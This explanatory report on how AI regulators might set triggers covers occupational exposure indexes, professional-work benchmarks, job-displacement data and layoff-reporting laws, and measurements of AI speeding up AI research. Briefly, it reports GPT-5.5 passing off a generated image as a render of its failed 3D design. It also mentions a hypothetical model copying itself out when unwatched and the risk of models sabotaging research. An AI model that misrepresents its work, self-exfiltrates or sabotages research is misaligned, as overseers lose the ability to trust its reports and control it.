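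For the published scores, experts graded a subset of 220 tasks. A grader from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels, and said which was better or called a tie. (The blinding was imperfect, since xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.) The best of the seven models they tested, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

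Comparable scores for newer models are harder to find. OpenAI's launch tables for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, list several other tests of professional work but not GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 points, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Those points rank models against one another, so they don't measure how close any model is to a professional.

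The other test is the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 whole projects, such as product animations, floor plans and audio editing, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

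In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the Chinese-language report 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. None of the other 12 entries on the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, exceeded 5% in July 2026.

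The increase came partly from better models and partly from changes in how the agents were run. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more professional software, and a second AI agent that criticized the first one's drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50, because it costs more to run.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,320 tasks that experts wrote | 240 projects, mostly real freelance jobs |
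| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Success | An expert finds the model's work as good or better | A reasonable client would accept it as at least as good |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score, July 2026 | No comparable figure | 15.8% |

### Why the scores were so far apart

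In late 2025, a reader could conclude from one paper that AI had nearly caught up with professionals and from the other that it could do almost none of their work. Differences in grading explain little of this gap, because both tests compare the model's work with a human professional's and count a tie as success.

The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval covers activities common to many professions, such as writing and web search, so its results show that AI can help with a job but not that it can finish a whole project. The projects in their own Remote Labor Index mostly need visual or audio work, at which the models of 2025 were weak. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents tested on the index also had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software.

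Brand and Burnham also cite the greater length of the freelance projects as an explanation, but the Center for AI Safety's July results showed that success rates did not fall as human working time rose, and if anything rose slightly. The models still failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes.

Top scores on the two tests still differ widely. The gap grew from about 45 percentage points at launch to 70 in February 2026. Even if no model had improved on GDPval since then, the gap would have been 58 points in July. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra would probably do better on the freelance projects, but they would need to improve a lot to close the gap.

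Suppose a law had imposed new duties once AI matched professionals on half of their digital work. AI had reached that threshold on GDPval by February 2026 but had not reached it on the Remote Labor Index by July. Brand and Burnham think that even very high scores on both tests would indicate a change in how people do these jobs more than the end of the jobs, because every task comes with clear instructions and requires no discussion with a client or colleague. A threshold on either test would need its own justification, because "half of the work" means very different things on the two tests.

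### Employment weights and rare skills

A regulator who wanted one exposure figure for the whole economy would have to average across occupations. The usual way is to weight each occupation by its share of employment:

I = Σ sᵢ × eᵢ

Here sᵢ is occupation i's share of all jobs, eᵢ is the exposed share of its tasks, and the sum runs over every occupation. If employment stays the same, a change in eᵢ moves the index by sᵢ times that change.

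| | Share of employment | Exposure before | Exposure after | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist occupation | 0.01% | 0% | 100% | 0.01 percentage points |
| Clerical work | 10% | 50% | 70% | 2 percentage points |

The specialist occupation has 16,000 people in a workforce of 160 million. AI has gone from being no use to them to speeding up everything they do, yet the index has moved only 1/200 as much as it did for a moderate improvement in office software. If the specialists are experts in dangerous viruses or in breaking into industrial control systems, the improvement that moved the index less may matter far more for catastrophic risk.

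The specialists' effect on the index would be too small to distinguish from noise in the ratings. In the 2023 study, average beta exposure across occupations was 30% with human raters and 34% with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the rater, a difference 400 times as large as the specialists' effect.

Other weights help only a little. If the specialists earned five times the average wage, weighting by pay would raise their effect to about 0.05 points. A regulator could instead track each occupation's exposure separately and respond when any one jumps, but with about a thousand occupations it would get many false alarms. Eloundou and colleagues note that their method gave barbers a curiously high exposure.

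A short list of sensitive occupations would be more manageable. But the exposure score for virologists would still count all of their tasks, including writing reports and training staff, so it could rise a lot even if AI improved only at paperwork. Selecting only the dangerous tasks would amount to designing a dangerous-capability test.

Tests of paid work have the same blind spot for a different reason. GDPval favors occupations with large total wages, so it rarely includes small specialties. The Remote Labor Index draws on work that clients buy from freelancers online, which rarely includes virology.

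### Who would do the rating, and how ratings age

Exposure ratings describe language models in general, so an index built on them could be used to set when duties begin for the whole industry, but not to identify which developer needs oversight. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score each model separately, which makes them easier to tie to a legal duty.

The choice of raters would be contentious. Three of the four people behind the 2023 ratings worked at OpenAI, and the raters were the four themselves, contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4. The four acknowledge that the human raters did not know many of the occupations well. Human and GPT-4 ratings matched only 66% of the time under the beta weighting. These weaknesses are tolerable in exploratory research, but a trigger based on such ratings would let a regulated company help decide whether its own duties had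 begun.

A regulator could use workers as raters instead. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gathered more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks taken from O*NET, so large-scale independent rating is feasible.

Exposure ratings would also have to be repeated. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) warn that policy research still relies on the 2023 ratings, which describe models from early that year. But new ratings can depend heavily on which model produces them. Lund and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 rating instructions to three newer models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold among their ratings. If one model's rating were 20% and another's 72%, a legal threshold between those figures would be met under only one of them. The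 models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, which include much laboratory science.

The list of tasks also changes. O*NET has had 12 quarterly updates since 2023, which added, dropped and re-rated tasks. An index could cross its threshold because of an edit to this government database, even if AI had not changed. Freezing the list would prevent that, but the index would then miss new kinds of work.

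Tests of paid work avoid some of this guesswork, but they take many hours of human evaluation. For GDPval's published results, experts made nine comparisons of each model's work on each of 220 tasks. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so each model required about 2,000 hours of expert time. The Remote Labor Index takes less time, roughly 140 hours per model, because its evaluators average 11 minutes per judgment.

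AI graders would cut the cost further, but they are not yet accurate enough to decide a legal question. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI grader on older models until its results matched those of human evaluators. The grader then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. It still ranked the models mostly in the right order, so it could help a regulator decide which ones to examine first.

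The testing set-up also affects scores. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully, along with other small changes, raised its GDPval win rate by five percentage points. A developer hoping to stay under a threshold could leave out such improvements. A fair rule would have to specify the tools, time and budget in advance and update them as better tools appeared.

### Misuse and loss of control

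O*NET lists lawful work, so it has no entry for releasing a pathogen or holding a hospital's computers to ransom. It includes some similar legitimate tasks, such as looking for weaknesses in a network, but their exposure ratings reflect raters' judgments of how much time a model saves. Those ratings do not capture the danger in California's definition, which is that a model gives expert-level help to someone who could not otherwise get it. A model that saves an experienced virologist a fifth of her time falls short of the 50% line, but it might still get an amateur past a step he could not have completed alone.

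The 2023 ratings were also lowest in some of the areas where a regulator would most want a warning. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure tended to be lower in occupations for which science skills are important and higher in those that depend on programming or writing. That may have accurately described the models of early 2023, but a broad index can rise a long way because of office work before it reflects any change in the sciences.

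Exposure ratings do not measure the risk of losing control of a model, because they assume that the model does what the worker asks. Two models with the same skills would get the same rating even if one tried to copy itself to outside computers whenever nobody was watching.

Tests of paid work sometimes produce evidence about a model's behavior that the score leaves out. In one architecture project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to deliver a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic images of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator and submitted that as the image of its design. A regulator worried about deceptive AI would want to know this, but the automation rate reflects only whether the project passed.

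### The case for a broad index

Exposure is useful as an early sign of general ability. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures on adoption and growth come late. A tester, however, can give a model professional work as soon as its training ends.

Testers also do not need the developer's financial accounts. Anyone can test a downloadable model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, although Z.ai earns too little to count as a large developer under the state laws. A lab that releases nothing, as Safe Superintelligence originally planned, would still have to give testers access.

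A test's breadth can also be useful. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having trained for the test, would probably have many of the general mental skills that people have. Such a system would probably be of some help to an attacker. Mertens and colleagues collected worker evaluations that show AI improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If dangerous skills improve in the same way, a rising index would give regulators time to prepare.

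That last condition is doubtful, because the tasks in the study were ordinary office work. Skills can improve unevenly from one model to the next, as test results for GPT-6 Astra show. On a test of writing attacks for recently discovered software flaws, it scored 39.0%, up from 5.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores also rose sharply on one set of automated office tasks, from 18.1% to 41.4%, but only from 47.4% to 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. A regulator tracking the office tasks would have noticed a more capable model, and one tracking the design tasks would have noticed little change, but neither would have learned from those scores that Astra could break into well-defended browsers.

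## Job displacement as a trigger

Job displacement covers jobs that people have lost, or never got, because of AI, while exposure ratings and tests of paid work concern jobs that AI could do. Three states have adopted rules that make employers disclose AI's part in layoffs, and members of Congress have proposed a national version. None of the state AI safety laws uses displacement as a trigger, but a legislator who saw mass unemployment as the main sign of powerful AI might want to add it.

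### Why displacement is a causal claim

Suppose an insurance company employs people to write letters to customers. If they use AI to draft the letters faster, AI is assisting them. If AI writes letters that the company would otherwise have paid someone to write, that is labor substitution. It becomes displacement if someone loses a job or misses out on one as a result. This does not always happen, because the company might move its letter writers to other work, or its lower costs might attract so many customers that it hires more people.

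To say that AI displaced three of a company's ten letter writers, one needs to know how many the company would have had without AI, which nobody can observe. If the cuts came during a recession, the company might have made them anyway.

Economists usually estimate the missing number by comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI, before and after the technology arrived. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, give figures for Americans aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If both groups start at 100, the comparison looks like this:

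| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 110 |
| More exposed occupations, if they had kept pace | 100 | 110 |

Shortfall = (110 − 89) / 110 ≈ 19%

How much of the 19% is displacement depends on how the exposed occupations would have grown without AI, which payroll figures don't measure. If they would have grown as fast as the others, all of it is displacement. If high interest rates would have kept them at 100, AI accounts for an 11% loss. If they would have fallen to 89 anyway, AI accounts for none of the loss.

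### Payroll records from the US and Denmark

The American figures come from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, and ranked occupations mainly by the exposure ratings from 2023. They found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%. The gap appears only among young workers, and it has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks.

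Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. The sample is large enough to reveal a change in one age group within months. But their method ranks occupations and doesn't identify which employers adopted AI, so it cannot fully separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that affected the same occupations.

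Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did have information on who used AI. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations such as software developers, office clerks and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out anything larger than 2%. (The study's first version ruled out effects above 1%, as FlowingData (2025) noted.)

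Employment had also declined among young Danes in several exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the decline. Young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of that fall.

Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, so they cannot show the effects of models from the past two years. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses effects shared by both groups. If every employer stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to replace them, the two groups would look alike. Humlum and Vestergaard call this shared effect the "missing intercept" and give reasons to think it was small. One is that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark.

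### A natural experiment with a coding assistant

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), the most convincing study of that year, avoids much of this trouble by using the timing of companies' software contract reviews. It covers 5,414 companies that together employ 38% of US programmers. All of them already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, when it launched its AI assistant Copilot for businesses in January 2023. Each company had a schedule for reviewing its GitHub contract, and buying Copilot was easiest during a review. The schedules predated Copilot, so an early review was unrelated to a company's hiring plans.

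A year after its review, a company was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a company still waiting for its review. Among companies that adopted because of the review, Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring fell 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. The companies did not lay off more people, and their technical headcount did not measurably change.

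Raymond and Dillon can also explain why earlier studies disagree. Studies that compare occupations may blame AI for a slump that has other causes. Even at companies that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 to forces that affected companies generally. Studies that compare adopters with other companies may instead credit AI with growth it didn't cause, because the adopters were already growing faster.

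That may partly explain why *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found that, among 21,559 US firms, the heaviest spenders on AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting it. Both studies have commercial ties. Two of the three researchers on the spending study work for Ramp, which supplied the spending data, and Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

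| Study | Data end | Main result | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind | How much of the gap AI caused |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | No average effect above 2% | Effects shared by adopters and non-adopters; effects of later models |
| Raymond and Dillon | June 2025 | Technical hiring down 29% at firms that adopted early | Whether people found work elsewhere; effects of other AI tools |

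Together, the studies indicate that AI has likely reduced entry-level hiring in some coding jobs, but they show no sign of mass displacement so far. A trigger based on total employment would not have fired.

### Sources of delay and error

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* in August 2026 with data through June, and they promise monthly updates on a public dashboard. Better evidence about causes has taken longer to publish. The Danish results came out about 15 months after the data ended, and the Copilot results about 16 months after. A regulator could therefore use recent figures whose meaning is uncertain, or wait for more trustworthy figures that describe AI as it was more than a year earlier.

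Even the fast measure depends on the method used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a 13% decline for July 2025, using a model that adjusted for changes at each firm. They now put the gap for the same month at 15%, using the simple comparison in the table above. A law with a 14% threshold would have taken effect under the second method but not the first.

Business cycles can produce employment data that look like AI displacement. If employers stop hiring for a year for reasons unrelated to AI, workers who turn 26 leave the 22-to-25 age group and no new recruits replace them. That group shrinks by about a quarter, while older groups still gain workers from younger ones. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of this research, includes the argument that some estimates of entry-level losses may partly reflect this effect.

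Layoff notices are available sooner than any study. Under state versions of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers must warn workers and the government of large layoffs 60 days ahead in California and 90 in New York. The notice may still come long after the company began using AI. Notices also leave out smaller layoffs and cuts in hiring. In New York, a mass layoff must affect at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). An office of 600 could therefore cut 150 people at once without filing. A company that stops hiring juniors, as the Copilot adopters did, has no layoff to report.

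Employers also have reasons to misreport AI's role in layoffs. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming weak sales, while admitting it to a state labor department may bring bad publicity. The two available counts differ widely. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the cuts it tracked. New York has asked since March 2025 whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a layoff. After a little more than a year, the National Law Review found that over 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed technology. The counts cover different places and periods, but those differences can hardly explain why no company cited technology in New York.

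### Laws and bills on reporting AI layoffs

According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 951, the state's new layoff-reporting law, policymakers lacked reliable data on how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026. The final version applies when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, relocation or closure (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The employer's notice must then give the number and type of jobs lost, the functions that technology will take over and the kind of system responsible. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The text sets no start date, and California laws without one normally take effect the following January 1, but Giella gives the date as July 2027.

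Earlier drafts of the bill would also have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI, or pay up to $500 a day (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). Legislators replaced that requirement with a request for a report on the subject by January 2028. The bill still covers layoffs, but the American studies find the effect in hiring.

The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would cover both. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting* lists layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining among what large companies and federal agencies would report. According to CIO Dive, reports would be due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The government might therefore not learn of a layoff on January 2 until the end of April.

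New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Governor Hochul had not acted on it by early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

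| Rule | Does it cover reduced hiring? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff-notice checkbox | No | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | No, layoff notices only | In effect since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | No, but the state must study it | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yes | Passed in June 2026; awaiting the governor in early September |
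| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Yes | Sent to a Senate committee in November 2025; House version introduced in June 2026 |

The federal bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

These rules would produce useful data, but they do not solve the causal problem, because the employer's personnel department still has to decide whether AI was a "substantial" cause of each layoff. If heavier duties depended on the answer, companies would have more reason to deny that AI was the cause.

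### Benefits and profit-sharing

Job losses make a much better trigger when the duty is to help people who have lost jobs. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October 2026, would extend unemployment benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to 52 when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The bill's supporters present it as protection against AI, but its trigger doesn't have to mention AI, and doesn't, because people out of work need income whatever the cause. This avoids the hardest estimate, how many job losses AI caused, and removes the temptation to misreport the cause.

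The threshold is high. If unemployment started at 4.5% in a labor force of 170 million, about 6.8 million more people would have to be out of work before benefits lengthened. That is nearly 50 times the number of job cuts that companies blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Delay would hurt families, but Congress could lower the threshold or pay benefits retroactively, whereas it would have no similar remedy after a pandemic.

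Another approach is to have AI companies pay. Supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's bill say it would have the industry fund job training and a stronger safety net (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. For example, a company might pledge 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion, and a company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe 20% of the extra $300 billion, or $60 billion.

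Profit is a very late sign of danger, but its timing is about right for a pledge to share profits, because a company cannot share money it has not earned. The pledge also works whether the profits came from replacing workers or from selling something new. It has legal and practical weaknesses. For example, a court might not enforce it against such a powerful company, or the company could book its profits in a subsidiary that never signed.

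### Two hard cases for catastrophic risk

A customer-service model could answer calls for banks and phone companies so well that 400,000 people lose their jobs, even if it can do little besides look up accounts and follow scripts. A displacement trigger would put its developer under the strictest oversight, perhaps including tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, which it clearly cannot. The harm to the workers would be serious, but safety testing would not help them.

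A ten-person startup might have a model that redesigns viral proteins, and thirty laboratories might use it to speed up vaccine research without cutting any staff. The same model could help someone make a virus spread more easily between people. Because it displaced nobody, no displacement trigger would apply to it. A lower threshold would cover more call-center software and still miss this model. Even if the model eliminated 500 laboratory jobs, the loss would be far too small to show up in any of the studies above.

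It would also be hard to link job losses to a particular developer. Layoffs happen at the companies that use AI, and one company may use models from several developers. Copilot, for example, first ran on an OpenAI model and later on others too. Like exposure ratings, displacement figures could at most trigger duties for the whole industry.

### Dependence on AI and human leverage

A defender of displacement triggers could reply that mass displacement matters to catastrophic risk whichever model causes it. People have power over institutions partly because institutions need their work. Employees can strike, officials can refuse an unlawful order, and governments rely on taxes from wages. If AI does most of the work, those checks weaken. Switching the AI off also becomes harder, because few people are left who can do the work. A government might then keep running a system it had good reason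 to distrust.

This argument is persuasive, especially for loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires harm from a single incident, so it would mostly exclude such a gradual shift. Under this argument, displacement is a sign that people could do less about a dangerous model, not that any particular model is dangerous.

The number of jobs lost is still a crude measure of dependence. Replacing 1,000 power-grid operators would leave a country more dependent on AI than replacing 100,000 telemarketers. Dependence can also grow without job losses. The Danish workplaces reorganized tasks around chatbots without cutting hours, and staff who stop practicing a skill may eventually be unable to do the work themselves.

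The larger problem is timing, because by the time statistics confirm widespread displacement, workers have already lost much of the leverage the trigger was supposed to protect. A regulator worried about dependence could act sooner by asking hospitals, banks and power companies how long they could operate without AI, and requiring them to keep enough trained people to run without it. Displacement figures would help the regulator decide which industries to ask first.

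## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI research acceleration measures how many times faster AI development proceeds because AI systems do part of the work. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models do more research work, which raises total research effort and yields still more capable models. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.) Replacing the labor of telemarketers with AI makes telemarketing cheaper but does not make AI more capable in this way.

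Oversight may not keep up with faster AI research. If a lab's models improve at twice the old rate, then in the 17 months that the lab can wait under California's revenue test, they will make as much progress as they used to make in nearly three years. People may also check less of the research itself. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that if AI writes code fast enough, researchers no longer have time to read it. A flaw, or deliberate sabotage by a model, could then pass into the next model unnoticed.

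Job displacement figures would not show AI speeding up AI research, because AI labs employ a small share of the national workforce and can keep hiring while AI takes over more of the work.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Claims that AI is speeding up AI research can refer to the share of work AI does, the productivity of each researcher, the overall speed of research, or the speed at which models improve. The figures for a single company can differ several-fold depending on which one the speaker means.

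The share of work that AI does is the easiest measure to collect. AI writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Tom's Hardware. But AI can do a large share of the work and speed it up only a little, because people may spend most of their time writing the rest of the code or doing things other than coding.

Individual productivity is how much more one researcher gets done with AI. Under the definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI makes employees four times as productive if the company would be just as happy to lose the AI and have everyone work four times as fast, including in meetings. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely under this definition. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that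 by October, the average estimate in informal emoji polls of staff on Slack was about 12 times.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Kwa also recalls a METR experiment from 2025 in which open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. (Many of those programmers were new to the tools, which is no longer true at Anthropic.)

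Overall research speed is how quickly the whole lab finds better methods, and it depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people. Capability growth is how quickly the models improve, which depends on better methods and the amount of computation used in training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

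### From ten times to 1.2 times

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 hours on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 2 hours, and the researcher finishes the same work in 22 hours, a speedup of 40/22, or about 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2.

A productivity gain of 1.8 for each researcher speeds up the lab's research by less than that, because experiments still have to wait for computer chips. Kwa uses a formula in which research speed is researcher productivity to the power 0.55 times experimental computing to the power 0.45. Capability growth speeds up even less, because part of it comes from training models with more computation, which faster researchers do not increase. The table assumes that better methods normally account for half of all progress.

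| Quantity | Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, half of the work | Assumed | 10 times |
| Individual productivity | 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) | 1.8 times |
| Overall research speed | 1.8^0.55, with no extra computing | 1.4 times |
| Capability growth | 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1 | 1.2 times |

A lab in this position could truthfully say that AI does half of its old work ten times faster, even though its models improve only 20% faster than before.

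The example slightly understates individual productivity because it assumes that researchers always need code and other work in the same proportions. Kwa shows that this cannot be true at Anthropic. If it were, total code could at most double, yet in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Either they moved toward research that uses more code, or much of the code is worth little. In a model that lets researchers shift their effort, eight times the code implies that productivity rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa estimates around 2.5, since AI probably helps most with the code that matters least. If AI also takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the figure falls to about 2. Kwa presents this as a personal view, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

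By Kwa's formula, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double overall research speed. Doubling capability growth would take more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast, and that researcher productivity would have to rise by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the gain needed today at perhaps ten times, because the easy discoveries are made first and each later one takes more work. This is close to the 12 times in Anthropic's polls, although both numbers are very rough.

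A legal threshold of "twice as fast" means little until the law specifies what has to double. Anthropic's staff reported that their individual productivity had more than doubled by March 2026, but in November the company was still debating whether capability growth had doubled in speed.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic's threshold is for capability growth. It appears in the July 2026 version of the company's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, under the name "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

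- The company observes or expects that overall capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

METR calls this an early-warning threshold. It also covers what the company "expects," so Anthropic can meet it before the doubling shows up in finished models. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Meeting it seems unlikely to stop development. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rival labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

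OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for automated research too. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework (April 2025), rates a model "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures individual productivity, and reaching it triggers stricter security. The "Critical" threshold is met by either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a full generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

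The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that have helped speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. Another level covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

These thresholds could take effect years apart. OpenAI's "High" level requires only a good assistant, which a lab might have before its models start to improve any faster. The "Critical" level would come very late, since by Kwa's formula even a fivefold increase in research speed would require researchers to be about 19 times as productive. Anthropic's doubling threshold falls between the two, which is a sensible place for a warning, but it requires the company to measure a rate of progress and explain its cause.

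### Anthropic's finding and METR's review of it

Anthropic reports every few months on the risk of catastrophe from automated research. Its February 2026 Risk Report rated that risk as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it completely.

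In its next Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. One reason was that the company's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to reveal much about its models.

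Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version of the report, which METR read and Brinsa describes. The company's central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From numbers in the same document, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". That seems right, because the 0.03 difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, yet it put the company below its own threshold.

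In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns how fast models are improving, and the danger can start growing quickly before any model is able to cause a catastrophe.

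### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published the most thorough outside measurement so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

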